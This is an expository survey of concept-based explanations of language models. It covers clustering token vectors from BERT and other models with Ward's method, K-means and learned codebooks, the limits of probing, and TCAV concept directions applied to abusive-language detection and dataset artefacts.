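# Concept-based explanations of language models: clustering learned concepts and finding shared themes across datasets

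## What a concept-based explanation says

A concept-based explanation describes what a language model has learned, or why it produced a particular output, using ideas a person can name, such as "praise for the actors" or "names of ice-hockey teams". Other kinds of explanation point to single words in the input or single units in the network. Concept-based methods can also describe a large collection of texts, using the language model only to process them. Typically, an algorithm groups the model's internal vectors, a person or a second language model names each group, and researchers check whether the same group appears in other data.

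Concept-based explanation is part of interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network can learn to spread a concept over many units (cited in Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). This is one reason to look at whole vectors instead of single units.

### From words to vectors

A language model computes with numbers, so it first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. Much of this research examines BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. BERT adds information about each token's position and passes the sequence through a stack of layers. The smaller version has 12 layers and the larger one has 24 (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, 2019). In a step called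 attention, each layer computes weights for pairs of tokens and uses them to mix information from the rest of the text into a new vector for every token. A token representation is the vector for one token in its context at a given layer. In the smaller BERT, it has 768 numbers.

Older systems stored one fixed vector per word, so "bank" had the same vector in a sentence about a river as in one about a loan. When a model also uses the surrounding words to compute the vector, the two sentences give different vectors for "bank". *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured this effect in BERT and two other models of the time by averaging the cosine similarity between a word's vectors in different sentences (1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles). The average fell in the higher layers, and a single fixed vector could account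 for less than 5% of the variation in a word's vectors. Much of that variation has little to do with meaning. "The", "of" and "to" had some of the most changeable vectors, although they don't have a wide range of senses.

The distance between a word's senses also depends on the layer. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) followed words such as "bank" and "mouse" through three models, from the small GPT-2 to one with 32 billion parameters. The vectors for two senses of a word were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved partly back together, while the model's next-word predictions differed most at the end. The disagreement with Ethayarajh may be partly due to measurement. Ethayarajh subtracted the similarity between random words at each layer, which is almost perfect in the last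 layer of GPT-2, whereas Scott and colleagues compared raw vectors. For anyone who groups vectors by distance, the choice of layer and measure affects which distinctions show up.

Tokens with nearby vectors tend to have something in common because a language model learns by predicting words from their surroundings, which tends to give similar vectors to tokens that fit similar surroundings. The distributional hypothesis, which *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge* (2020) traces to Harris in 1954, holds that the contexts a word occurs in can represent its meaning. Grammar and position also affect which tokens fit, so a group of neighbours may share a form but not a theme.

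Coenen and colleagues gave BERT 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing the word "die" and plotted its vectors for the word as points on a map. Three meanings of the word formed clearly separate clusters, and within one cluster the points were roughly ordered by the number of people dying. The researchers also averaged the vectors for each known sense of a word and assigned new occurrences to the nearest average. This scored 71.1 out of 100 on a standard test of word senses, which shows that the positions of the vectors carry information about meaning, though always picking the most common sense already scored 64.8.

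A whole text can also have a vector, called its document embedding. According to *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), the standard method is to use the vector of a special classification token that BERT adds to every input, and one alternative is to average the vectors of all the tokens.

### Highlighted words and a named concept

A classifier might label the film review "The plot is thin, but the two leads are a joy to watch" as positive. An explanation by highlighting scores each word by its contribution to that label and might mark "joy" and "leads". This shows the reader which words contributed most, but not how the classifier used them. "Joy" might count as a cheerful word in general or as part of a compliment to the cast. A concept-based explanation finds the group of vectors that includes this review or its key words and shows the other members. If they are all reviews that admire the acting,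 the explanation is "praise for the cast".

*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) presents a method of this kind. It first groups the vectors from the classifier's training texts. For a new text, it scores the input tokens, as highlighting does, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up half of the total score, and assigns each of their vectors to one of the groups. ChatGPT, which is not given the classifier's prediction, then describes what the group has in common with the new text.

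In one example, the classifier wrongly labeled a negative film review positive. The matching group mixed praise and complaint, and ChatGPT found no clear relation between its members. When the researchers replaced "laughing" with "kidding" in the review, the classifier labeled it correctly, and the new matching group consisted of negative opinions. A reader could have suspected the error from the mixed group, but hardly from a highlighted word. But these examples are hand-picked, and a group that fits a text well may still have played no part in the prediction.

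### What counts as a concept

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) loosely define a concept as a meaningful group of words linked by meaning, grammar or spelling. Examples include ice-hockey teams, words that begin with "anti", and verbs in the first person singular. An algorithm sorts words into groups called concept clusters, and a cluster counts as a concept only if a person can recognise what links its words and give that link a name, called the concept label. Dalvi and colleagues set the other clusters aside as uninterpretable, but allow that BERT may have learned relations that people cannot see.

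The definition extends easily from words to texts. For example, reviews that praise the cast form a meaningful group. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), follows Dalvi and colleagues but defines a concept as a description, in terms people understand, of a pattern that a model has learned to represent. This definition assumes that the model has learned the pattern, which a meaningful group of words is not enough to establish.

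A researcher can also supply the concepts in advance. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) mentions a study of sentiment classification with two of them, "Positive Adjectives" and "Neutral". The researcher collects examples of each and tests whether the model's vectors distinguish them. Because people have labelled the examples, the researcher can check the results against the labels, and Feldhus and Kopf value such data for controlled experiments. However, this method cannot find concepts that the researcher did not list, so a study with only those two would never report "praise for the cast".

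Dalvi and colleagues derived concepts from the data by clustering BERT's vectors. (Sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few learned directions, are another way to do this.) One of the BERT clusters held decimal numbers that were percentages, and its nearest neighbour held decimal numbers that were sums of money. Both kinds of number usually get the same grammatical tag, "cardinal number". Of 1,000 clusters in BERT's last layer, 30% matched a single part-of-speech tag, meaning that at least 90% of their tokens carried it. About 23% matched a pattern of capital letters, possibly including some of the same clusters, and each of the other supplied lists matched fewer than 10%. When the researchers merged the grammatical tags into nine broad classes, half of the clusters matched one. BERT's groupings are finer than the standard grammatical categories, but many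 still fit within the broad classes.

Discovered concepts still depend on human choices, because someone has to pick the probe dataset, the texts that are run through the model to find its concepts. Dalvi and colleagues used sentences from 2018 news and found concepts relating to footballers, politics and places in Germany. Cookbooks would have produced different clusters from the same model. Feldhus and Kopf make the general point that descriptions are limited to the concepts in the underlying data.

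### Three claims about one cluster

One cluster from the news sentences contained names from the Arab region. It included "Musa", which came from a list of footballers with no mention of anyone's origin. One could make three different claims about this cluster: that the names have something in common, that BERT represents their regional origin, and that BERT uses the origin when it produces an output. Dalvi and colleagues warn that a system for judging loan applications should not rely on the background of an applicant's name. The warning is sensible, but the cluster alone does not show that any system relies on it.

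Researchers can find out whether words or texts have something in common by reading them, comparing them with texts outside the cluster, and checking that the label picks out new cases. The model hardly matters for this purpose. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) pass texts through one "reader" model even when a different model wrote them, because they want to learn about the texts.

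Whether the model represents the common property depends partly on what "represent" means. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish several meanings that philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists tend to conflate. In the weakest sense, an internal state represents anything it reliably varies with, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A stricter sense requires the information to be relevant to a goal or in a form that later stages could easily read. The strictest requires the system to actually use the information.

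The usual way to test whether a model represents a property is to use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property from the model's vectors. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the information, but the model may not use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes recovered linguistic properties even from models that could not have used them for their task. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes one safeguard, which is to test the probe on a control task as well and count only how much better it does on the real one.

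Testing whether a model uses a piece of information requires intervening on the model by removing the information and observing how the output changes. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) holds that a system represents information only if it uses that information to perform the task in question. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to one task makes the notion less general. They disagree about what the word "representation" should mean, but the test for use is the same on either view.

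In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased information from BERT's final vectors and measured how well it still predicted words. Before the erasure, a probe could predict from these vectors whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Erasing that information didn't reduce BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.0% before and 94.2% after. Erasing information about broad parts of speech lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. BERT may have used the phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so the null result applies only to the last stage of the computation.

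A newer model shows a similar gap. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compared the 100 internal features of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct most closely aligned with a truthfulness probe to the 100 to which the model's True/False answer was most sensitive. Only 12 were on both lists. Removing shared features flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, while removing features only on the probe's list flipped 6%. This is one probe in one model, but it is enough to show that finding a concept represented in a model is poor evidence that the model uses it. An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model does use.

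### Looking for themes across datasets

A shared theme is a concept that appears in more than one dataset because the texts have content in common. For example, complaints about price might form one cluster in hotel reviews and another in headphone reviews.

Finding shared themes helps researchers compare corpora because it also shows where they differ. Jiang and colleagues compared the answers of Grok-4, a 2025 chatbot model from xAI, with those of nine other models to the same prompts, and found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities in the question more often. Shared themes can also help researchers audit training data. In the data for Tulu 3, an open language model, the same team found that a particular format of mathematics prompt was associated with the phrase "I hope it is correct" in the answer, and that the model had learned this pattern.

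A third use is to judge whether a model will work on texts from other sources. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained small language models on seven collections of web pages and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. The model trained on the C4 collection scored 30.5 on C4 and 54.8 on another collection, DCLM, where the model trained on DCLM scored 32.3. A classifier that has learned to recognise good films by praise for the cast may likewise do poorly on hotel reviews, which rarely contain such praise.

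Datasets also differ in ways unrelated to what people wrote about. LMSYS-Chat-1M is a large collection of chatbot conversations in which placeholders beginning with "NAME_" replace personal names. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, found such markers in 28% of its conversations. An algorithm could easily group those conversations into a distinct cluster that would reappear in every new sample from LMSYS, but the cluster would reflect a privacy measure. A regularity like this, which comes from how a dataset was collected or formatted, is called a dataset artefact.

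Deleting the placeholders does not make the sources look alike. Suh and Chang removed all the markers they had found in seven collections of conversations, hid the chatbots' replies, and asked a simple classifier to name the source from the users' words. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. When they matched pairs of collections for topic, type of request, the way conversations continued, and length, accuracy at telling the two apart fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points, to between 75% and 83%, with chance at 50%. Reading a sample by eye can also miss differences between sources. Mansour and Heckel asked two machine-learning researchers to tell C4 from a similar collection, FineWeb, and they were right 63% of the time, compared with 88% for a small neural network.

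It can also be hard to tell whether a pattern comes from what the texts are about or from how the dataset was collected. Jiang and colleagues found that a question-and-answer format tended to occur with software in the Pile, a large mixture of texts for training language models. The texts behind this pattern were discussions in the style of StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites and one of the Pile's main sources. People do discuss software there, so the theme is real, but its link to the question-and-answer format owes much to the compilers' decision to include StackExchange.

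## Grouping token representations into clusters

How researchers make a cluster partly determines whether it reflects a theme or an accident of data collection. Most studies of token representations follow the steps that Dalvi and colleagues used on BERT in 2022. They chose a corpus, filtered its words, ran the sentences through the model and kept the vectors from one layer at a time. Then they set the number of clusters, K, used an algorithm to sort the vectors into K groups, and listed each group's members with the sentences they came from. Later studies mostly replaced the algorithm, because the original needs too much memory for large datasets.

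### Filtering the words

Dalvi and colleagues drew 250,000 sentences, or about 5 million tokens, from their news corpus. Mainly to reduce memory use, they then removed words that occurred only once or more than ten times, along with all closed-class words (grammatical words such as "the" and "of"). That left about 210,000 tokens, roughly 4% of the sample.

This filter would remove "bank", which must occur far more than ten times in 250,000 news sentences, so no cluster could show whether BERT separates its senses. Names of people and places are often rare and so more likely to remain, which may partly explain why 29 of the labels that annotators later gave to the clusters refer to a region of origin, such as Brazil or Myanmar.

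In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) drop words that occur fewer than five times and sample 20 occurrences of each remaining word. This keeps a frequent word like "bank", but the sample may miss its rarer sense. If one in 50 uses refers to a river bank, a random sample of 20 will miss that sense about two times in three.

In *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2023) measured the effect of filtering words by frequency. They clustered vectors from layer 20 of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, with and without the words that occurred fewer than 5 or more than 1,000 times. Removing those words halved the data and cut coverage, the share of part-of-speech tags that at least one cluster matches, from 56% to 29%. (A match here required 95% of a cluster's words to have the tag, instead of 90%.) They conclude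 that more data gives better concepts, but the test changed the kind of word as well as the amount of data. Some tags, such as the one for determiners, consist almost entirely of very common words, so clusters can't match those tags once the words are removed.

### Extracting vectors at a layer

Where BERT splits a word into pieces, Dalvi and colleagues average the pieces' vectors to get one vector per word. They cluster each layer separately, and the clusters differ between layers. To compare the layers, they count matches between the clusters and the supplied tags and word lists in every layer.

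In the embedding layer, where the vectors do not yet contain any context, many clusters consisted of words that share a string of letters. These clusters became rarer with every layer. Clusters that matched grammatical tags were most common in the middle and higher layers. Clusters that matched WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, were most common in the lowest layers, such as clusters for family relations and directions in space, and became rarer after the middle layers. Clusters of words that stand first in their sentence appeared almost only in the last layers, and they show a regularity in BERT's vectors rather than a theme of the news.

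Researchers explaining a classifier's output have a reason to prefer the last layer, because the classifier computes its answer from it. The last layer is a less obvious choice for surveying what the texts are about.

### Ward's criterion

The algorithm that Dalvi and colleagues chose is agglomerative clustering. It starts with every vector as a cluster of its own, merges two clusters, then merges two more, and continues until only one is left. To choose which two to merge, they used a criterion that Joe Ward published in 1963. At each step the algorithm picks the merger that adds least to the total squared distance between the vectors and the centres of their clusters, where a centre is the average of a cluster's members. Großwendt, Röglin and Schmidt (2019), in *Analysis of Ward's Method*, give the cost of merging clusters a and b as

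cost(a, b) = n_a n_b / (n_a + n_b) × (distance between the centres)²

where n_a and n_b are the numbers of members.

Suppose a model's vectors had two numbers instead of 768, and a small corpus contained "bank" four times. Two uses are about money, with vectors (0,0) and (1,0), and two are about rivers, with vectors (5,0) and (5,2). At first every cluster has one member, so the fraction is 1/2, and each merger adds half the squared distance between the two vectors to the total squared distance from the cluster means. Joining the money uses, which are 1 apart, adds 0.5, and joining the river uses, which are 2 apart, adds 2. The smallest increase from joining a money use with a river use, (1,0) with (5,0), would be 8.

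The algorithm therefore joins the money uses first and the river uses second. The two clusters are now centred at (0.5,0) and (5,1), and the squared distance between their centres is 4.5² + 1² = 21.25. Each cluster has two members, so the fraction is 4/4, or 1, and the value for joining the two senses is also 21.25. The jump from 2 to 21.25 shows how much further apart the senses are than the uses within each sense.

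The fraction in the formula makes the value for each merge depend on the sizes of the clusters as well as the distance between their centres. At a given distance, the value is half the squared distance for two single vectors, almost the full squared distance for one vector and a cluster of 1,000, and 500 times the squared distance for two clusters of 1,000. Because the pair with the lowest value merges first, small groups tend to merge early and large ones stay separate for longer.

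Großwendt and colleagues prove that each merger increases the total squared distance by at least as much as the merger before it. The mergers therefore form a tree that can be cut at any height, and a single run provides a clustering for every possible K. However, the algorithm never undoes a merger, even one that later turns out to be poor. In the worst cases they construct, the total squared distance exceeds the best possible value by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For well-separated data, they prove that the total is at most twice the best possible if the centres are more than about 4.8 times as far apart as the distance from any member to its own centre. In the "bank" example the ratio is about 4.6, slightly too low for the guarantee to apply, but the algorithm still finds the best pair of clusters.

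Murtagh and Legendre (2011), in *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method*, found that two functions in R, a widely used statistics program, both offered a "ward" option but gave different trees for the same input, because one expected squared distances and the other did not. If a study's only description of its clustering is "Ward's method", readers may not have enough detail to reproduce its clusters.

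The method's main limit is memory, because the algorithm stores the distance between every pair of vectors. Doubling the number of tokens quadruples the number of pairs. Dalvi and colleagues put the requirement at about 400 GB for 200,000 vectors. With the same scaling, the 5 million tokens they started with would have needed about 250,000 GB.

### Choosing K

The tree contains a clustering for every K, so someone has to choose where to cut it. One common aid is the elbow method, which uses the K after which adding clusters no longer reduces the total squared distance by much. For the four uses of "bank", the total is 23.75 with one cluster, 2.5 with two, 0.5 with three and 0 with four. The bend is clearly at two, which is the number of senses. Another aid is the silhouette method, which compares each vector's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster, and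 favours the K that gives the best-separated clusters.

Neither method gave Dalvi and colleagues reliable results on BERT's vectors, so they set K to 1,000 by hand. They wanted to avoid many clusters with more than 1,000 tokens, which tend to mix several concepts, or many with fewer than five different words. Hawasly and colleagues later used 600. Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, also looked for an elbow, found no clear one, and settled on 350.

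The curve may have no bend, because words group together at many scales. The annotation guide of Dalvi and colleagues mentions a cluster of American rock bands whose nearest neighbour in the tree is a cluster of British ones. With a smaller K the two would merge into "rock bands", and with a still smaller K they might merge with other musicians. All of these are reasonable concepts, but a claim such as "BERT distinguishes American from British bands" depends on where the researcher cut the tree, and so does a count of the model's concepts. Comparisons between datasets also depend on the cut, since one theme may form a single cluster in one corpus and three in another.

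The effect of K also depends on the filter. With 210,000 tokens and 1,000 clusters, the average cluster has 210 members. No word occurs more than ten times, so a cluster of that size must contain at least 21 different words, even if they have little in common. Without a filter, a few frequent tokens can dominate the clusters. Sharma and colleagues, who study programming languages, therefore removed every token that occurred more than 15,000 times, such as "int" and the semicolon. They also discarded any cluster with more than 15,000 tokens.

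### Listing the members in context

Clustering produces numbered lists of words. To make them readable, Dalvi and colleagues show each list as a word cloud, with more frequent words larger, next to the sentences the words came from. *ConceptX* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2022) turns this display into an annotation tool that also lets users look up unfamiliar names on the web.

A cluster can be misread without the sentences its words came from. One BERT cluster contains "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" together with "Maid", "Nanny" and "housekeeper", and the word list alone suggests women and domestic jobs. However, one of its members comes from a headline that praises welfare staff for good "housekeeping" after they uncovered an error in disability benefits, which has nothing to do with women or homes. Language models that name clusters also need the context. When Sharma and colleagues asked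 GPT-4o to label clusters of code without showing it the surrounding lines, it called "<" an opening bracket, although the sign restricted a data type. Annotation studies have examined whether people generally find the clusters meaningful.

Applying the clusters to new text also requires a rule for assigning new tokens to them. Dalvi and colleagues first assigned each token to the cluster with the nearest centre, but this was inaccurate because the clusters had irregular shapes. They then trained a classifier to recognise the clusters. It reached 75% precision on held-out data, and they kept only its most confident assignments.

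### K-means

K-means avoids the table of pairwise distances. As Bertrand, Mephu Nguifo and colleagues (2025) describe in *A K-Means, Ward and DBSCAN repeatability study*, the algorithm first places K centres, usually at random. It then assigns every vector to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its assigned vectors, repeating these two steps until nothing changes. Like Ward's method, it aims for a small total squared distance for a given K, but it needs to store only the vectors and the centres, so memory grows in proportion to the data.

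A drawback of K-means is that its result depends on the starting centres. Suppose K = 3 and the centres for the four uses of "bank" start at (0,0), (1,0) and (5,0). The use at (5,2) joins the nearest centre, which moves to (5,1), and the algorithm stops there. This gives one river cluster and two money clusters of one member each, with a total squared distance of 2. Ward's method joins the money uses instead and reaches 0.5. Researchers usually run K-means several times from different starts and keep the best result; Hawasly and colleagues used ten starts. Results can vary even when the start is fixed. Bertrand and colleagues found that the K-means function in scikit-learn, a popular Python library, could give inconsistent results when it ran on more than two processor threads.

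Hawasly and colleagues compared K-means with Ward's method on BERT models fine-tuned to label words with linguistic tags, so they knew which categories to expect. On the same 245,000 tokens, 60% of K-means clusters matched a part-of-speech tag, compared with 48% of Ward clusters, and coverage was 60% for both. With all 906,000 tokens, 68% of K-means clusters matched and coverage rose to 76%. K-means produced more medium-sized clusters, while Ward's method produced more small ones and a few very large ones.

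This is good evidence that K-means does nearly as well at finding grammatical categories, but weaker evidence about finer concepts. A cluster of ice-hockey teams and a cluster of unrelated surnames would both match "proper noun", so the score cannot show whether an algorithm finds the teams.

The Leaders algorithm is a compromise. It passes through the data once, replaces groups of close neighbours with their averages, and applies Ward's method to the averages. It made it possible to use all the tokens and improved on Ward's method alone, but it still needed over 390 GB, and its result depends on the order of the data.

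### A learned codebook

Yu and colleagues replace the clustering algorithm with a small neural network, which they call VQLC, for Vector Quantized Latent Concepts. At its centre is a codebook, a list of K vectors called codes, with K set to 400. The language model itself stays fixed. For each token representation, the network does three things:

1. An encoder transforms the representation slightly. It consists of a linear map plus a small non-linear correction.
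2. A quantiser finds the code nearest to the encoder's output and puts that code in its place.
3. A decoder tries to reconstruct the original representation from the code alone.

Two tokens with the same code therefore get the same reconstruction. To keep the error low, the network has to give the same code to tokens whose representations are similar. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, has two parts:

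loss = (reconstruction error)² + 0.25 × (distance from encoder output to code)²

The second part, the commitment loss, keeps the encoder's outputs close to the codes. VQLC is closely related to K-means. If the encoder and decoder left every vector unchanged, the reconstruction error would be exactly the distance that K-means reduces. Unlike K-means, VQLC can reshape the space somewhat before measuring distances in it.

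Choosing the nearest code is not differentiable, so the researchers pass the decoder's gradient straight back to the encoder. They don't use gradients to train the codes, but move each one towards a running average of the encoder outputs assigned to it. If no token has used a code for 100 training steps, the procedure can move it to a token that the current codes represent badly.

After training, Yu and colleagues freeze the network, pass all the training tokens through it once more, and average the encoded vectors assigned to each code. Each concept consists of this average, called the concept vector, and a list of the tokens assigned to that code. They prefer the average to the code itself because the code is still influenced by earlier stages of training, when the encoder was different.

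To test how the methods scale, they clustered between 10,000 and 500,000 token representations of film reviews from Qwen2.5-3B, an open model by Alibaba. Hierarchical clustering used 229 GB of memory at 200,000 tokens and failed on anything larger. At 500,000 tokens, K-means needed 17.5 GB and VQLC needed 2.5 GB, up from 1.9 GB at 10,000. The table shows these figures alongside earlier ones from Hawasly and colleagues, who used BERT's smaller vectors.

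| Study | Method | Tokens | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawasly and colleagues | Ward | 245,000 | 450 GB |
| Hawasly and colleagues | K-means | 906,000 | 13.6 GB |
| Yu and colleagues | Hierarchical | 200,000 | 229 GB |
| Yu and colleagues | K-means | 500,000 | 17.5 GB |
| Yu and colleagues | VQLC | 500,000 | 2.5 GB |

Yu and colleagues measured ordinary memory for hierarchical clustering and graphics-card memory for K-means and VQLC, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is too large for this to matter much. The case for VQLC over K-means is less clear. K-means was slightly faster, taking about 7 minutes on the full 500,000 tokens, compared with 9 for VQLC. VQLC saves memory by reading the data in small batches, but some versions of K-means do the same. Better concepts would be a stronger argument for VQLC. Its results are competitive when the researchers remove a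 concept from the model's vectors, though not the best on every dataset.

### Code models and pairs of layers

Sharma and colleagues applied the pipeline to models trained on program code. They ran 30,000 code snippets through CodeBERT, a relative of BERT, and grouped about 310,000 tokens with K-means. Some clusters were based on spelling, such as variable names that end in "1", and others on grammar, such as "public", "private" and "protected". One cluster contained mathematical functions, including "abs", "floor" and "pow". Another contained "function" from JavaScript and "def" from Python, which do the same job. Because these two words have little spelling in common, their cluster is a better candidate for a shared concept than most.

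*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extended the codebook to concepts that span layers. Each layer of these models adds its result to a running vector, so the next layer contains much of the same information, and clustering every layer separately finds it repeatedly. The paper's network takes a vector from a lower layer, such as BERT's layer 8, assigns it to a code, and tries to reconstruct the vector at a higher layer, such as layer 12. The decoder in this version also receives the lower-layer vectors directly. This lets the codes mainly represent broader concepts, but it also means a good reconstruction does not prove that the codes carry the information that passes between the layers.

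The same study offers some of the best evidence on codebook size. The researchers trained codebooks of 50 to 1,200 codes on film reviews and calculated how many codes were effectively in use, giving less weight to rarely used ones. About 30 of 50 codes were effectively in use, compared with 139 of 400 and 185 of 1,200. Different concepts had to share a code in the small codebook. Most of the extra codes in the large one were rarely used, and the researchers suspect that a codebook of that size splits concepts into fragments.

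### One cluster per token

Ward's method, K-means and VQLC all assign each token to exactly one cluster, but a token can have several properties. A person's name in a football report may be German, a first name, a footballer's name and the first word of its sentence. Dalvi and colleagues let a cluster have several labels, and give a group of this kind as an example. These labels describe what the cluster's members share, but each token still belongs to only one cluster. The footballer's name "Musa" was grouped with names from the Arab region, so it could not also belong to a cluster of footballers. A reader who looked only at the clusters might conclude that BERT had not encoded "Musa" as a footballer's name, when the token's vector may encode both properties.

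A single assignment also cannot show how strongly a token belongs to its cluster. A fifth use of "bank", in a sentence about a branch office on the riverside, might have the vector (2.7,0.5). It lies almost halfway between the two centres but slightly nearer to the money centre, so K-means with those centres would assign it to the money cluster, just like the use at (0,0). At (2.9,0.5), it would be assigned to the river cluster. A small change in the vector can therefore change the explanation, and the list of cluster members does not show which tokens were close to the boundary.

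The same word can fall into different clusters depending on its context. In the film reviews that Garg and colleagues studied, "entertainment" in a negative review was assigned to a code whose tokens came mostly from negative reviews, and in a positive review to a code whose tokens came almost all from positive ones. This separation captures the reviewer's attitude but no longer shows that both reviews discuss entertainment. Sharma and colleagues found the reverse problem in models of programming code, where some clusters mixed control flow, error handling and variable names, and fitted no single label. They suggest that these clusters capture interactions between several concepts. The clusters may also arise because the algorithm has to assign every token to a cluster, even tokens that fit none well.

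## Describing a text by several concepts at once

A clustering algorithm has to group the review "The plot is thin, but the two leads are a joy to watch" with either praise for the cast or complaints about the plot. Other methods score each text on every concept, so this review can score high on praise for the cast and low on complaints about the plot. They represent each concept as a direction in the model's vector space, called a concept direction, and assume that a text has more of the concept the further its vector extends in that direction.

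### Directions from examples

Researchers can find a concept direction using examples of the concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method for doing this in image classifiers, called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). To study stripes, for example, a researcher runs photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs through the network, takes the vectors from one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of vectors. The concept direction, v, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped examples.

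The second step tests whether a small move along v would raise the network's score for a class, such as "zebra". Let f(x) be the vector for input x at the chosen layer, and let h be the class score that the rest of the network computes from that vector. The sensitivity of the class to the concept is the slope of h in the direction v:

sensitivity(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient, ∇h, lists how fast the score changes with each number in the vector. The TCAV score is the share of inputs for which the slope is positive:

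TCAV score = (inputs in the class with sensitivity above 0) / (all inputs in the class)

Suppose a film-review classifier uses vectors of two numbers, and the direction for "praise for the cast" is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient at one positive review is (3, −1), the sensitivity is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1, so more praise for the cast would raise the positive score. If the gradient at another review is (1, −2), the sensitivity is −1. If 80 of 100 positive reviews have a positive sensitivity, the TCAV score is 0.8. The score doesn't depend on the size of the effect, so a concept that raises the class score very slightly for every input gets a 1.

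Any two sets of inputs produce a direction, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random sets, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This removed a result in which dots seemed important for recognising zebras.

They also tested the method on networks whose behaviour they could check. They trained four classifiers on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions that named the class, and varied how many of the captions were wrong. Networks that had relied on the captions did badly when the captions were removed, and the TCAV scores for "image" and "caption" closely matched this behaviour. When 50 people tried to judge from maps of important pixels whether a network relied on the image or the caption, they were right 52% of the time, against 50% by chance.

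A direction can reflect more than the concept it is named after. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" direction, and the top three showed pinstripes, presumably because the example photographs of CEOs included suits. Similarly, example texts chosen for a theme can share a platform or format, which the direction may also reflect.

### Abuse that a classifier misses

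*Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2022) applied TCAV to abusive language classifiers based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. The researchers trained one classifier on Wikipedia comments from before the COVID-19 pandemic and tested it on two collections of tweets from the pandemic, both about hostility towards Asian people. In COVID-HATE, 85% of the abusive tweets were explicit, with insults or profanity. In East-Asian Prejudice, only 8% of the abusive tweets the researchers checked were explicit, and the rest were implicit, such as "it is not covid 19 but wuhanvirus".

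The Wikipedia classifier ranked a random abusive tweet above a random harmless one 74% of the time in COVID-HATE but only 64% of the time in East-Asian Prejudice (chance would give 50%). To find out why, the researchers chose 100 example tweets for each of several concepts. The classifier's mean TCAV score was 0.96 for explicit anti-Asian abuse and 0.00 for the implicit abuse from East-Asian Prejudice. A classifier trained on East-Asian Prejudice scored 0.90 for the explicit abuse and 0.87 for the implicit abuse. These scores are consistent with the Wikipedia classifier's weaker performance on East-Asian Prejudice and suggest that the classifier learned from its older training data to react to insults and profanity.

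A score of zero could still mean a weak reaction to implicit abuse, because the researchers changed how TCAV finds a direction. When they used a linear classifier, the results depended so much on the choice of random tweets that they could not reproduce them. They instead used the average vector of five concept examples, and repeated this with 1,000 random draws. An average also includes whatever all tweets have in common, which seems to lower the abuse score, since averages of random tweets had a TCAV score of 0.00 rather than about 0.5. A concept has to outweigh this common part before its TCAV score can rise.

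Nejadgholi and colleagues used the directions to choose new training data. They averaged each new tweet with two explicit examples and recomputed the TCAV score, which falls if the new tweet is not explicit. They then added the 3,000 lowest-scoring tweets from the East-Asian Prejudice training set to the Wikipedia data and retrained the classifier. Given an abusive and a non-abusive tweet, the retrained classifier ranked the abusive one higher 81% of the time, up from 64%. Adding the 4,000 tweets about which the classifier was least confident gave 69%, and adding all 16,000 gave 72%. The researchers chose the best number of tweets on the same test data, which inflates these figures, but their method also did better than selecting by low confidence at five of the six sizes they tried and equally well at the other.

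The same approach can check for dataset artefacts. In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (2023), Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues warn that classifiers tend to learn a false causal link between a label and a concept that is over-represented in the data. For example, if most tweets about the pandemic in a training set were abusive, a classifier might treat any mention of the pandemic as abuse. A researcher can test for this with a direction built from harmless tweets about the pandemic.

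### Factorising the vectors

Non-negative matrix factorisation finds directions without any examples of a concept. Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *COCKATIEL*, use it to explain text classifiers. They collect texts, or sentences from texts, that the classifier puts in one class, and stack their vectors from a late layer into a matrix A with one row per excerpt. The algorithm then looks for two smaller matrices whose product is close to A:

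A ≈ U Wᵀ

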